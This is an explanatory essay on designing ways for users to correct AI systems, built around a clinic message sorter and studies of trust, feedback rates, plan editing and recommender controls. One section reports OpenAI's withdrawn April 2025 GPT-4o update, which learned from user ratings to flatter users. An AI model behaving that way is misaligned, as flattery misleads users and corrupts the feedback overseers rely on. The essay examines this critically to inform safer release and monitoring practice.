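Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity directly. Their image and text experiments also differed in the medium, the number of items and the kind of correction. All participants in the text experiments saw the words behind each label, but those in the image experiment saw no reasons for the boxes. Effort doesn't clearly explain the different results either. Redrawing boxes is more work than clicking a label, but the text experiments took longer overall (19 and 24 minutes, compared with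 11), and correcting the words did no measurable harm.

The researchers also asked different questions about trust. In the face-detection experiments, the trust statements were about how the system performed at the time, such as whether it "performs reliably". Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people whether they would trust the model to sort their boss's email, just after telling those who had given feedback that the model was about to learn from it. Those people could reasonably have been thinking of the improved model when they answered. This would explain why naming words lowered their rating of the weak model's accuracy but raised their trust in it, and why feedback didn't raise trust in the strong model, which had little room to improve. It doesn't explain why correcting words left perceived accuracy unchanged in the textbook experiments.

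No experiment has tested this reading, but the clinic could test it cheaply. One group of testers would correct a factual label, such as whether a message mentions a fever, and another would correct a judgment, such as whether the message can wait until tomorrow. Both groups would rate the sorter as it is now and as they expect it to be after the update. Until someone runs such a test, designers shouldn't promise that a correction control will build trust, or leave one out for fear of destroying trust.

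### Choosing to use an imperfect model

Ratings of trust matter less if people use the tool anyway, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) examined whether they do. People often abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. In the experiments, participants had a financial incentive to forecast well and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result.

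The preference held even when the researchers allowed only very small adjustments. People seemed to want some control over the result but to care little about how much they had. For the clinic, this suggests that an "urgent" button beside each message may encourage adoption as much as a full panel of word weights.

These participants changed individual forecasts, and the algorithm did not learn from their changes. The result therefore supports letting nurses move a message (guideline 9 on Microsoft's list) more than it supports letting them retrain the sorter. It is also compatible with the face-detection result, because Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people would use a tool they could adjust, while Honeycutt and colleagues measured what people thought of a tool after correcting errors in 90 photographs. A nurse might choose the sorter because she can overrule it, then think less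 of it after several days of having to do so.

People want to be able to give feedback. Smith-Renner's workers rated the importance of this option at an average of 6.4 out of 7 with the weak model and 6.3 with the strong one, with no significant difference between the groups. But people who want the option may not use it during a busy shift. All of these feedback experiments required people in the feedback groups to give feedback on every item, so we can't tell from the results how often people would volunteer it.

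### The effort of answering a model's questions

Many correction tools use active learning, in which the model picks the examples for people to label, usually those it is least certain about. This reduces the number of labels needed, but it turns the user into a source of answers. People tend to dislike this role, as Maya Cakmak and colleagues found in 2010 with robots that kept asking their teachers questions. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reports that people were more receptive when a robot asked about features, such as whether colour mattered, and thought such a robot more intelligent. Later robots asked questions only under certain conditions, such as after a person had given an uninformative example.

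Ghai and colleagues then tested whether explanations make the role more bearable. They had 36 crowd workers teach a model to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group of 12 only labeled the cases the model selected. A second group saw the model's prediction first and accepted or rejected it. The third group also saw a bar chart of the five features that had most influenced the prediction, such as occupation or marital status. Each worker gave 20 answers to each of two models, one that had just started learning and one that had already learned from 200 labels.

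Workers who had done well on practice questions labelled more accurately with the explanatory bar chart than with the prediction alone. Workers who had done badly labelled less accurately with the chart, because they more often agreed with the model when it was wrong. This is an anchoring effect, in which a person's judgment stays too close to an answer they have already seen. Anchoring is a particular problem for correction, because a label that repeats the model's mistake cannot help the model improve and may entrench the error.

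Effort also depended on the person. People with some knowledge of AI reported a higher workload when they were given explanations, perhaps because they studied the charts more carefully. Explanations reduced satisfaction among people with a low need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking hard). Each group had 12 people and there were many combinations of traits and ratings to test, so any one of these differences could be due to chance.

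The study's clearest positive result was that explanations lowered people's trust in the beginner model. On a five-point trust scale, people who saw explanations gave the beginner model 2.4 and the experienced one 3.0, while people who only answered questions gave the beginner 3.1. Lower trust was the right response because the beginner model started out little better than guessing. A team that treated every fall in trust as a failure would have wrongly counted this result against the explanations.

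All three groups also got harder questions as the model learned, and the share of their answers that matched the true incomes fell from about 64% to 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Those later answers made almost no difference to the model's accuracy. If the sorter keeps sending nurses the messages that are hardest for it to sort, they will see many borderline cases in a row with no sign that their answers help, and they may reasonably stop answering.

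Open comments from the group with bar charts also suggest what people want to tell a model. Most of the usable comments were about the weight of a feature ("marital status should be weighted somewhat less"), and people usually mentioned just one feature. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni take this as a sign that people comment on whatever surprises them most and ignore the rest. So if a nurse leaves a word alone, she doesn't necessarily approve of it.

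### When people edit an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's work by editing its plan or supervising its actions. In the study, 248 crowd workers used an assistant for six everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and carried out its actions in a simulation. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the assistant worked, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the six plans had faults.

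Letting users edit the assistant's plans helped with one faulty plan but harmed good ones. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the assistant always missed one. When users could split the step, 10% to 13% of attempts succeeded, up from none. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and the assistant succeeded 95% of the time without user involvement. When users could edit the plan but not supervise the work, the success rate was 75%.

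Whether editing is worthwhile thus depends on how often plans are faulty. Let q be the share of faulty plans, r the chance that a user's edits rescue one, and h the chance that they spoil a good one. Editing helps overall only if

q × r > (1 − q) × h

In the currency and alarm tasks, where editing made the largest difference, r was about 0.10 and h about 0.20 when nobody supervised the work. At those values, editing does more good than harm only if more than two thirds of plans are faulty. When people also checked each action, r was about 0.13 and h about 0.07, and the threshold fell to 35%. The exact values mean little because they come from two tasks, but they show how a second check helps by catching some of the damage done in the first.

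Better agents produce fewer faulty plans, which lowers q and gives people more chances to spoil a good one. But two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the harm. People had to write plans in an unfamiliar format with exactly one action per step, so some of the damage was formatting errors. The researchers also defined a single correct outcome for each task. A scientist who edits an agent's research plan often adds something the agent couldn't have known, and scoring the plan against a predefined outcome wouldn't capture that.

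Supervising the actions helped more consistently, though mainly on one task. When the assistant planned the trip, it tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could intervene raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%, so most of them still let the wrong itinerary through.

Neither kind of involvement made people better at judging when to trust the assistant. In the study by He and colleagues, a judgment counted as correct when a person trusted a good plan or distrusted a faulty one. Every group averaged about 50%, the score someone would get by trusting all six plans. In each group, between 73% and 97% of people wrongly trusted the faulty plans. The plans were well organised and plausible, and one participant admitted mostly leaving them unchanged because "they looked fine".

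Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising actions increased effort. People felt less confident about whichever stage they had worked on. The judgments of trust suggest that this lower confidence wasn't directed at the faulty plans, where it would have been useful.

### Designing for these effects

The most direct way for a designer to deal with false expectations is to put the facts on the screen. A notice after a correction reaches only the nurses who make one, so the inbox also needs a permanent line such as "The sorter learns only from messages you move". After each update, nurses should be able to see what changed, as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend. If last week's corrections made no measurable difference, the tool should display that too.

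The clinic can show nurses a fairer sample of the sorter's work so that they don't judge it by the mistakes they remember. A senior nurse checks 100 randomly chosen messages each week, and the inbox displays the result, such as "94 of 100 in the right pile, 2 urgent messages missed". This follows from Honeycutt and colleagues' idea about memorable errors, but nobody has tested whether it works. The display should lower trust when the sorter is doing badly, so showing only the flattering number would defeat its purpose.

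Honeycutt and colleagues also suggest collecting feedback implicitly, from what people do anyway, so that they don't have to dwell on errors. Search engines learn this way from clicks. This method suits the clinic badly because nurses open the urgent pile first, and the sorter decides which messages go there. A model trained on the order of opening would mostly learn to reproduce its own sorting. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni mention that collecting feedback in a separate survey, without telling people that the explanations come from the system they use, could also protect trust. The clinic shouldn't hide this from nurses, who need to know it because they answer for patients' safety.

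While the sorter is weak, the clinic should put a correction control next to any explanation, because people who could see the weak model's reasoning but not correct it were the most frustrated. Once the sorter is strong, the clinic should make detailed feedback optional. A nurse who moves a message might see the words that most influenced the sorter and a short question she can ignore, "Was one of these misleading?"

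The tool can counter anchoring by hiding the sorter's label on a small share of messages until the nurse has chosen a pile herself. If a nurse agrees with the sorter much more often when she sees its label first, she is partly copying its output. New staff need this check most, because explanations misled the people who knew the least about the task. The check takes extra time, but a few messages a day are enough.

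The sorter should send its questions in a batch, at a time the nurse chooses, with a daily limit and a "not sure" button. The developers should keep checking whether the answers improve the model's performance on held-out messages, and turn the questions off when they no longer do.

An open invitation to edit an agent's plan is a poor safeguard, because people trust faulty plans and make needless changes to sound ones. It is better to direct their attention to details that only they can confirm, such as dates, amounts of money or the patient's name. He et al. suggest showing the action each step will trigger while the user edits, so that the user can see the effect of a change before the agent acts on it. Participants asked for an undo button. They also needed a way to change the plan after work had begun, since some noticed a missing step only after the assistant had passed the point where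 it belonged.

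## Releasing the tool and checking how it is used

Once the clinic puts the sorter into daily use, nobody requires the nurses to correct it. Each correction takes time a nurse could spend answering patients, and the benefit comes later and goes partly to her colleagues. A tool that did well in the study may therefore receive too few corrections to improve, or receive most of them from a few nurses whose patients are unusual.

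### How often people give feedback

People rarely give ratings in products they use in their own time. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant at Google. The 372 developers in their sample, all at least moderately active users, sent it about 36,000 messages and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of the answers (0.6%).

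The developers mostly reacted to poor answers in their next message. A language model classified about 7% of the messages as negative in tone and 1% as positive. Its labels matched the researchers' in 75% of the cases they checked. Nam and colleagues think people don't press the buttons because they have little reason to interrupt their work, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from logs.

A lack of feedback is hard to interpret because people end conversations both when they are satisfied and when they have given up. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied people often leave without giving any.

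*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that users who rate answers are self-selected and may mostly rate answers that were notably good or bad. The share of thumbs-down ratings is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model fails.

People also seldom tell an assistant what to remember. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT records of 80 regular users. Users had asked for 84 of these memories (4%), and the system had stored the rest automatically. Only 25 of the 80 people had ever asked for one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. Dash and colleagues identified requests by looking for words such as "remember", so they would have missed some, and conversation records wouldn't show a memory that someone deleted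 on the settings page. The figures cover only requests to remember something, which are one of the ways people correct an assistant.

A small group can give feedback at a much higher rate. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of software that helps specialists analyse patients' genetic data. Its 11 users submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations, and even the least active user did so for two thirds of their conversations. The trial asked them for feedback on each completed analysis. The clinic has only 15 nurses, so it could ask for feedback in a similar way for a few weeks, but it shouldn't expect that rate to last afterwards.

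### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube lets people reject a recommended video in several ways, and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested whether this changes what they see next. In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each of them to one of six groups. Five groups saw a "Stop Recommending" button on videos. In four of these, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals, such as "Dislike", and in the fifth it did nothing. The sixth group didn't get the button.

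The group whose button sent nothing to YouTube makes this a strong design. People who reject videos probably differ from people who don't, but the volunteers in this group rejected videos too, so any difference between them and the other groups should come from the signal that YouTube received.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, published in 2022, reports the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented. The study ran from December 2021 to June 2022 and analysed data from 22,722 people. Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video that the person had already rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs of videos, and a model estimated it for the rest.

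| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These percentages come from pairs the researchers had selected as likely to be similar. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that only about 2.3% of all recommendations were bad when the button did nothing. If the 43% reduction applied to all recommendations, the best signal would lower that rate to about 1.3%.

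In the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, YouTube rejects the conclusion that its controls don't work and objects that Mozilla did not consider how YouTube's systems actually work. A spokeswoman says the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers.

The disagreement is partly about what a button should do. Someone who presses "Not interested" on a horror film may be tired of horror or may dislike that one film, and Mozilla accepts that one press perhaps shouldn't block a whole topic. YouTube's reply is less convincing for "Don't recommend channel", which has a more specific meaning. Recommendations from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% of the total to 0.1%, but users would expect none. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some people had gone back to watch the channel, but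 thought this unlikely to explain every case.

A later audit seems to contradict Mozilla's. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used programs that played 40 videos on a political topic and then tried to remove the topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of videos on that topic from the homepage on average, compared with the 11% Mozilla found for the same button.

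Much of the gap may come from how people use the button. The programs pressed it every time the topic appeared and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each over the whole study, and they went on watching whatever they liked. The audits also defined "similar" videos differently, and Mozilla included the recommendations beside a playing video, which none of the methods the programs tried significantly reduced. A company that tested only with simulated users could conclude that its button worked well while most of its customers saw little change.

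Many people never find the control. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, and 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Of those who knew, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. Even among Mozilla's volunteers, who had installed an extension for this purpose, only about a third of those with the button ever pressed it.

Making the control easier to reach probably leads people to use it more. Mozilla's button took one click, while YouTube's own controls took at least two. People who had Mozilla's button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people who didn't. This difference was not statistically significant because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. It became significant when Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times (50 against 23 per 1,000). But this exclusion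 could bias the comparison, because the button affects how much feedback people give, so Mozilla's claim that it "more than doubles" feedback is too confident.

An audit of TikTok also found an effective control in an obscure place. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used test accounts to show an interest in a topic and then try to remove it from the feed. In a test with cooking, videos on the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". Users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find that option.

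Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again. The topic returned in significant amounts in five of 15 runs for accounts that had used the button, and in 11 of 15 for accounts that had only skipped videos. A person trying to avoid betting videos may watch one in a weak moment, although TikTok could reasonably treat renewed watching as renewed interest. The clinic also needs to decide whether a user's explicit correction or later behavior should prevail. If a nurse marks a type of message as routine and later opens several out of curiosity, the sorter shouldn't treat this as a reversal.

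### When feedback seems to have no effect

People give less feedback when they think a system ignores it, according to *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), a study behind the principles of explanatory debugging. Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman studied the Nest, which learns a heating schedule from how people adjust it. They interviewed 23 people, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. One difficulty was that the thermostat couldn't detect why someone had changed the temperature. A person who turns up the heat for a visitor on Tuesday doesn't necessarily want a warmer house every Tuesday. The study was qualitative, so it didn't measure how many ignored corrections it takes before people stop making them.

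The same thing could happen with AI assistants. *HEAMS* (2026) tested whether agents' memory systems carry out users' requests to delete or change memories. The best system erased 47% of the facts that users asked it to forget, and Letta, another well-known system, erased 19%. Other settings might have given better results. Still, a user who asks an assistant to forget an old address and then sees it again has good reason not to ask a second time. *HEAMS* recommends letting people delete memories directly instead of relying on the agent.

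At the clinic, nurses who see the sorter repeat a mistake they corrected might stop correcting it, leaving the sorter even less to learn from and making further repeats more likely. The notice that appears when a nurse moves a message can only describe how the sorter is supposed to use the correction, so the clinic could add a weekly note on the results. It might show that the sorter now handles nine of a nurse's 12 corrected messages properly, still gets two wrong, and has not used the last correction because a colleague disagreed with it.

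### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had the opposite problem with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. Their feedback did affect the model, but it helped make it worse. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added users' ratings to these signals and changed how the model used memory and newer data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own.

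The combined update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared tasks, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares it with the old one, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy.

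OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, which reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test had a weakness that any team collecting corrections could repeat. One of its measures was the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. A flattering model can do well on that measure because people like flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and regret believing it only months later, after the test has ended.

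A sorter that learns from nurses' corrections could go wrong in a similar way. Nurses open the urgent pile first, so they notice most false alarms but few misses, the urgent messages sorted into the routine pile. Suppose 300 messages arrive, 30 of them urgent, and the nurses correct ten of the 12 false alarms but only one of the six misses. Ten of their 11 corrections then teach the sorter to choose "routine". After several updates, the results might look like this.

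| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 12 | 5 |
| Urgent messages missed | 6 | 10 |
| All errors | 18 | 15 |
| Corrections by nurses | 11 | 6 |

The nurses have less to correct, and accuracy has risen from 94% to 95%, but the sorter now misses a third of the urgent messages. A clinic that judged the sorter by the number of corrections would think it had improved. The weekly check of randomly chosen messages would reveal the misses if it covered enough of the messages sorted as routine.

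After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. These measures are sensible, but people who volunteer for early testing may not be typical users. OpenAI published no figures with its account and had released several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

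### Releasing the sorter in stages

The clinic can limit the harm from a bad release by starting with two nurses. For the first two weeks, the sorter labels their messages, but they still read every message in the order it arrived. A wrong label then delays nobody, and the nurses see every urgent message the sorter labeled routine.

Even if the sorter makes no serious mistakes in this pilot, the clinic can't be sure that it is safe. Suppose the two nurses receive 60 urgent messages and the sorter finds them all. A sorter that missed 5% of urgent messages would still have about a 5% chance of doing this well:

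0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046

To rule out a miss rate of 1% with the same confidence, the clinic would need about 300 urgent messages without a miss. It can collect more urgent messages by continuing the random checks in later stages.

In the second stage, one team of five nurses works from the two piles while the other ten continue as before. The clinic compares how long urgent messages wait in each group. If nothing goes wrong for a month, the remaining nurses start using the sorter too. Each later update should pass the checks on held-out messages and then go through the same stages more quickly.

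Before the release, the clinic should write down what would make it stop the rollout. For example, it might restore the previous version if the sorter delays two urgent messages in a week. A named person on every shift needs the authority and the means to do this immediately. Someone should also record the pilot nurses' vague misgivings and look into them before the next stage, because OpenAI's testers had noticed that something was off but couldn't say what.

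### What to track after release

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong with the corrections themselves. The thresholds in the table are starting points for a clinic of this size and aren't based on research. The clinic should adjust them once it knows what values are normal for it.

| Measure | Bad reading | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nurses who correct | Fewer than half correct anything in a month, although random checks still find errors. Or three nurses make most of the corrections. | Ask the others why they don't correct. Make the control quicker to use, and set aside time for it. |
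| Share of corrections that are right on audit | More than one in ten are wrong, or the wrong ones concern one type of message. | Stop training on that type until a senior nurse has set a rule. Remove the wrong corrections and retrain. |
| Undo rate | Nurses undo many moves within seconds, or many more than usual after an update. Or nobody undoes anything, although the audit finds mistakes. | For quick undos, move or rename the button. After an update, check what changed. If nobody undoes anything, check that nurses can find the option. |
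| Repeated corrections of the same fault | Nurses are still correcting the same type of message after two updates. | Trace one correction from the button to the model. If it arrived, collect more examples or write a rule. Tell the nurses what you found. |
| Complaints | Anyone reports that an urgent message waited in the routine pile. | Call the patient, search for similar messages, and restore the previous version if an update caused the fault. |

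The share of nurses who make corrections is hard to interpret without the random checks. If only four of 15 nurses correct anything, the sorter may be making few mistakes, or the other 11 may have given up on it. The clinic should also look at which teams the corrections come from. If most come from nurses who look after surgical patients, the sorter may improve for those patients and get worse for other patients.

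For the audit, a senior nurse relabels a random sample of corrected messages without seeing who corrected them or which pile they chose. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If five of 50 corrections are wrong, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%, so the clinic should combine several months of audits before it concludes that the nurses' accuracy has changed.

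Repeated corrections are the most direct sign that the tool isn't learning. The clinic can calculate them as

repeat rate = corrections of a fault that nurses had already corrected before the last update / all corrections

Suppose nurses make 40 corrections in a week, and 14 are to messages about swelling after an injection, a type of message they also corrected last month. The repeat rate is then 35%. Someone has to decide which messages show the same fault, and a short list of reasons beside the "urgent" button would make this easier. The list should be optional, because extra clicks discourage feedback.

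Complaints are too rare to measure accuracy, but they can come from people who never use the correction control, including patients. A fall in complaints isn't necessarily good news if the random checks still find as many errors. If people write to an assistant, a team can also look for frustration in their messages. In the Google logs, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. Frustration doesn't prove there was an error, though, since people also get annoyed by correct answers they don't understand.

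The clinic shouldn't use any of these records to assess individual nurses, because a nurse who expects her manager to count her mistakes has good reason to stop correcting the model. The clinic can collect ratings of trust in an occasional survey, but it shouldn't use them to decide whether to continue a release, because experiments have had conflicting results on whether giving corrections raises or lowers trust.

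### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

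The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The clinic's sorter could fall into either group, depending on its intended purpose, so a clinic in the EU should get legal advice before it buys or builds one. Article 14 covers control over the system's outputs and operation but doesn't require the model to learn from corrections, so a tool could comply and still repeat a mistake that someone has corrected.

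### Whether explanation-based correction has reached regular use

In 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggested building correction into tools that developers already used to inspect language models, such as the Language Interpretability Tool, so that people could respond to an explanation in the same place they saw it. Little published evidence shows that this kind of correction has since come into regular use. EXMOS and the system that soccer players taught, for example, were research prototypes.

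Large companies also study richer forms of correction without necessarily releasing them. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues at Apple (2025) had 21 professional designers comment on, sketch over or directly revise model-generated screens. They turned about 1,500 of these annotations into training data. Training on sketches and revisions improved the models more than training on ordinary rankings did, and the best model beat GPT-5 in comparisons by human judges. Designers already comment, sketch and revise at work, so the method might help with the shortage of feedback in real products. But this was a research study, so it can't show whether designers would keep supplying corrections in their normal jobs.

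The closest example in an everyday product is probably ChatGPT's option to mark a source behind an answer as irrelevant, which is much simpler than EluciDebug's word weights. Companies may use more advanced tools internally without publishing about them, but the forms of correction that have spread to ordinary users are mostly ratings, written instructions and editable memories.
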